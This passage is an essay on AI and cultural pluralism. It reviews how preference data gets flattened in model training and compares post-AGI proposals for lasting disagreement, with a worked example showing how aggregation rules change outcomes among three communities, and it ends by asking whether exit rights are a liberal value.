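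The training method needed a preferred image in each pair, so the researchers used majority votes. But according to *LIVS* (2025), which describes the dataset, roughly half of the comparisons were neutral. A participant might have been indifferent, torn between a better ramp in one square and a livelier market in the other, or unsure whether anyone would clear the snow from the ramp, which a picture can't show. A majority vote doesn't record which of these reasons applied.

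In a later comparison, people favoured the trained model's images more often than the original model's, though neutral judgements remained common, so the method still had some use despite the simplification. By Mushkani's own test, this is only a partial case of flattening, because participants had helped to choose the criteria and the dataset kept the neutral answers, even though the training compressed them. It is less clear whether participants could revise the categories later. Mushkani suggests training on each criterion separately and reporting neutrality as a result. Mushkani worked on the projects behind all three of the paper's cases, so the criticism is well informed, but the cases don't show how common flattening is elsewhere.

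Mushkani distinguishes outcome pluralism, in which a system's outputs vary, from procedural pluralism, in which the people affected have authority over its categories and rules. A company could achieve much of outcome pluralism by giving its model better data about the world's cultures, but procedural pluralism would require it to let others overrule its staff.

### Four plans for lasting disagreement

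The same difficulty arises in plans for a world with advanced AI, where some choices are expected to last for centuries or longer. Four recent proposals are meant to avoid picking one set of values for everybody, but they still rely on assumptions about what communities are like.

Liberal pluralism starts by rejecting domination. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a version in which nobody, however wise, may impose values on others. This includes a superintelligent AI that is confident it has found the right values. Exit rights enforce this rule by preventing communities from trapping their members.

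This plan assumes that a community is made up of individuals who could live somewhere else. It would allow a culture to disappear if its members freely chose another, but not if competitive pressure effectively forced them to. These cases can be hard to tell apart. If most young Hopi speakers moved to Phoenix for work and stopped using the language, nobody would have coerced them, but their parents might still feel that their people had lost something. For Hawaiians who regard the land as a relative, moving away means leaving part of the family behind.

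Exit rights also need an enforcer strong enough to overrule any community, and people can't have a right to exit from that enforcer. Liberals usually give this job to the state. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that digital minds would make the job harder, because a community could design minds that never wanted to leave, no matter how badly their lives went. The enforcer would then have to regulate what kinds of minds people may create.

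The philosopher William MacAskill would rather postpone choosing which future to aim for. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for his research organisation Forethought, defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but would still benefit from a good education. He suggests that some things would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, technological capability and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would also keep many futures possible and organise debate so that better arguments win over time.

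MacAskill calls his list provisional, and nearly everyone would agree with the item about catastrophe. The other items assume that a community wants more means to achieve its goals, whatever they are. A Buddhist community that aims to reduce craving might consider abundance a hindrance. A community that believes God has already revealed how to live may not see itself as a teenager or feel any need for a long debate about the question.

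Another problem is who would judge which arguments are better. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) note that an experiment may convince one community, while a sacred text or the word of an elder convinces another. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They doubt that people would agree on a single ethics even with unlimited time and information. They call the belief in eventual agreement the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They find the axiom in Yudkowsky's CEV, although CEV is supposed to leave things alone where people's idealised wishes don't agree.

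Leibo and colleagues replace the idea of convergence with a picture of society as a patchwork quilt, a metaphor from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The patches stay different, and laws, courts, customs and bargaining stitch them together. Leibo and colleagues draw four principles for AI from this picture: systems should have rich information about their setting, communities should be able to customise them, the systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval, and many overlapping bodies should share authority over them. The same underlying model might then be blunt in one place and careful to save face in another.

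The patchwork approach assumes that each community has norms its members know and that somebody can legitimately turn them into settings. If a village council sets the local AI tutor to teach girls less mathematics, the girls are members of that community too. Leibo and colleagues limit customisation by "broader societal constraints" and let the maker of the underlying model keep basic safety rules, so a company in California might decide how far the council can go. They also accept that some ties between communities depend on force, as when the US government made southern states desegregate their schools.

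Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, returns to the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a utopia made up of many different utopias. The article describes each culture by its integrity, or how well it passes itself on, and by how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Ramsahoye wants both to be high. One culture may spread everywhere if borders are open but cultures are weak, and strong cultures may trap their own members if borders are closed. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote the article's part on this trade-off, calls it the symmetry problem because a filter that protects a community from foreign ideas also keeps its members from hearing about alternatives.

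Ramsahoye suggests settling disputes in a parliament where AI representatives argue for the values of their cultures. This assumes that an AI can learn what a culture values, which current models do unevenly, and that each culture has a single view to learn. An AI that spoke for Cree people on whether machines can be kin would have to side with either Pechawis or his dinner guests, or report that they disagree and give up its vote. The parliament would also need a way for the people represented, such as a Buddhist nun in Sri Lanka, to dismiss the AI that speaks for them.

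Ramsahoye favours containing cultures with strong universalist or expansionist tendencies, and possibly excluding or even eliminating them if defences against their influence prove too weak. More than half of humanity is Christian or Muslim, and both religions seek converts. Many liberals also think their principles apply to everyone. The parliament would have to decide when persuasion counts as expansion, and its members would have very different interests in the answer.

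Ramsahoye also differs from Leibo and colleagues about how long cultural variety should last. Leibo and colleagues treat disagreement as permanent and don't see it as a failure. Ramsahoye considers it a lesser moral catastrophe if cultures stay different forever and nothing selects the better ones, and imagines an eventual synthesis of all worldviews. A community might reasonably want to know which of these outcomes a project aims for before joining it.

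### Three communities and three options

Each of these plans needs a way to make decisions that affect everyone. An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many preferences into one decision. A country has to decide how to use AI in its schools, hospitals and courts. Its three communities, P, Q and R, each score three options from 0 to 10.

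| Community | Share of people | Rapid adoption | Right to opt out | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Q | 30% | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| R | 20% | 0 | 10 | 6 |

P wants economic growth. Q thinks it is wrong for machines to teach children or judge people anywhere in the country. R mostly wants others to leave it alone.

| Rule | Rapid adoption | Right to opt out | Moratorium | Selected |
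|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 50% | 20% | 30% | Rapid adoption |
| Average score, weighted by population | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.2 | Right to opt out |
| Average score, one equal seat per community | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 | Right to opt out |
| The same, with Q recognised as two peoples | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | Moratorium |
| Lowest score from any community | 0 | 4 | 0 | Right to opt out |

The preferences are the same in every row. Counting first choices ignores that P finds the opt-out acceptable and that R strongly opposes rapid adoption. Averaging takes this into account but assumes that a point means the same to everyone, which Sorensen and colleagues warn may not be true. If each of P's points reflected a preference a third stronger than a point from Q or R, the population-weighted average would favour rapid adoption instead. P could also get its first choice by exaggerating, since giving the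 opt-out 0 instead of 6 would reduce that option's average to 3.2.

Recognising Q as two peoples changes the result, even though its population and preferences stay the same. The country might do this because Q has two languages, or two rival councils like those at Six Nations of the Grand River. If it then recognised P as two peoples as well, there would be five seats and the opt-out would win again, by 6.0 to 5.2 for the moratorium and 4.8 for adoption. Equal seats therefore give every community a reason to present itself as several peoples and its rivals as one, and whoever draws up the list of peoples may decide the outcome before anyone votes. The G20's membership is a real list of this kind, with one seat for the whole African Union, and an AI parliament of cultures would need a list too.

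Weighting by population avoids the problem, because splitting Q into two halves of 15% each doesn't change the average. But it would give the roughly 5,000 Hopi speakers almost no influence in a country of 340 million.

Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that lie between the plain average and the lowest score. To apply one, a planner chooses a number α, raises each score to the power 1 − α, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/(1 − α). The rule is the plain average at α = 0 and becomes the geometric mean at α = 1. As α grows, low scores matter more, until only the lowest counts. Even at α = 0.5, the four seats that chose the moratorium would instead choose the opt-out, by 5.8 to 4.8, because P gave the moratorium 0.

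Protecting the worst-off community in this way can give a tiny group something close to a veto. Suppose a sect of 200 people wins recognition as a fourth community and scores the opt-out 0. All three options then have a lowest score of 0, so the rule ranks them equally.

The scores also hide disagreement inside each community. Q's 4 for the opt-out could be the average of young people who would give it 8 and elders who would give it 0. Under an equal-seat rule, the country would then record Q as lukewarm about the opt-out and miss the disagreement between generations.

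There may be no neutral rule, but a planner can do better than picking one and reporting its winner. The organisers could fix the rule and the list of communities before anyone gives a score, then publish which options would have won under other reasonable rules and lists. The opt-out wins under three of the five rules above, and no community scores it below 4, which is a much better argument for it than its lead of 6.2 to 5.6.

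### Whether exit rights and neutral frameworks are liberal values

Q gives the opt-out only 4, although it seems like a natural compromise. Q's members could keep AI out of their own schools, but they would still share a country with people taught and judged by machines, and members' children could move to P. Q may see the opt-out as P's idea of freedom with an exemption for people who dislike it.

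Critics can make the same objection to exit rights in long-term plans. A right to leave treats membership as a choice, whereas many traditions teach that people are born with duties to ancestors, relatives or God. A planner who treats every way of life as one option among many is also already disagreeing with believers who think theirs is the true one. Leibo and colleagues themselves argue that supposedly neutral principles for AI import assumptions from particular moral traditions, and this applies to their own principles too. For example, dividing authority among many bodies will seem more natural to someone from a federal democracy than to someone who thinks one religious authority should judge moral questions for everyone.

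Defenders might reply that tolerance isn't a Western invention, and the examples of Ashoka and Akbar support this. But tolerance between communities is different from a right to leave one. The Ottoman Empire let Christians and Jews run many of their own affairs for centuries, while a Muslim who converted to Christianity could face execution. History therefore supports peaceful coexistence as a shared value better than it supports an individual's right to leave.

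*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* admits that committing to pluralism may itself lock in a value, but defends it as the commitment that leaves the most options open. People can still correct pluralism if it turns out to be a mistake, but they may never be able to undo a single set of values that someone has spread across the universe. This is a strong argument against imposing one culture on everybody, but it offers less reassurance to small peoples, because some losses under pluralism are also permanent, just as the stories that died with the Weyto language cannot be recovered.

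Another reply is that the framework needn't be permanent. It could resemble a constitution, which people can amend if enough of them agree. The post concedes that "hard to change" can become "locked in". The United States last amended its constitution in 1992, and a framework that powerful AI systems enforced might be much harder to alter.

Communities might also accept the framework without sharing the values behind it. Ramsahoye thinks that even a culture that would like to rule the world might settle for security in its own region. Leibo and colleagues note that people obey rules they dislike for many reasons, including self-interest, habit, fear of punishment and respect for the procedure. This argument avoids the charge that the framework imposes liberalism, but a bargain based on self-interest lasts only while each side benefits from it. A side that gained a decisive advantage from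 AI might no longer have a reason to keep its promise.

Liberals do best to concede that exit rights are a liberal value and defend them openly. The people who would use these rights are members of the community too. When leaders say that leaving is foreign to their culture, they are also speaking for the daughter who wants to leave, and Narayan's work on selective labelling gives good reason to ask who benefits from that claim. Refusing her a way out isn't neutral either. This defence doesn't prove that every tradition should agree, but it lets people argue openly about a disagreement that the word "framework" hides.

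It also leaves open how much a community must do to make exit possible. At a minimum, nobody may stop members from leaving. A more demanding standard would require enough schooling, money and outside contact to make leaving a realistic choice. Ramsahoye would permit non-violent intervention against regimes that trap their members. The more demanding the standard, the more it restricts how parents raise their children. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Those children could legally leave the community as adults, but they would be less prepared to earn a living outside it. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the three children had told the court what she wanted.
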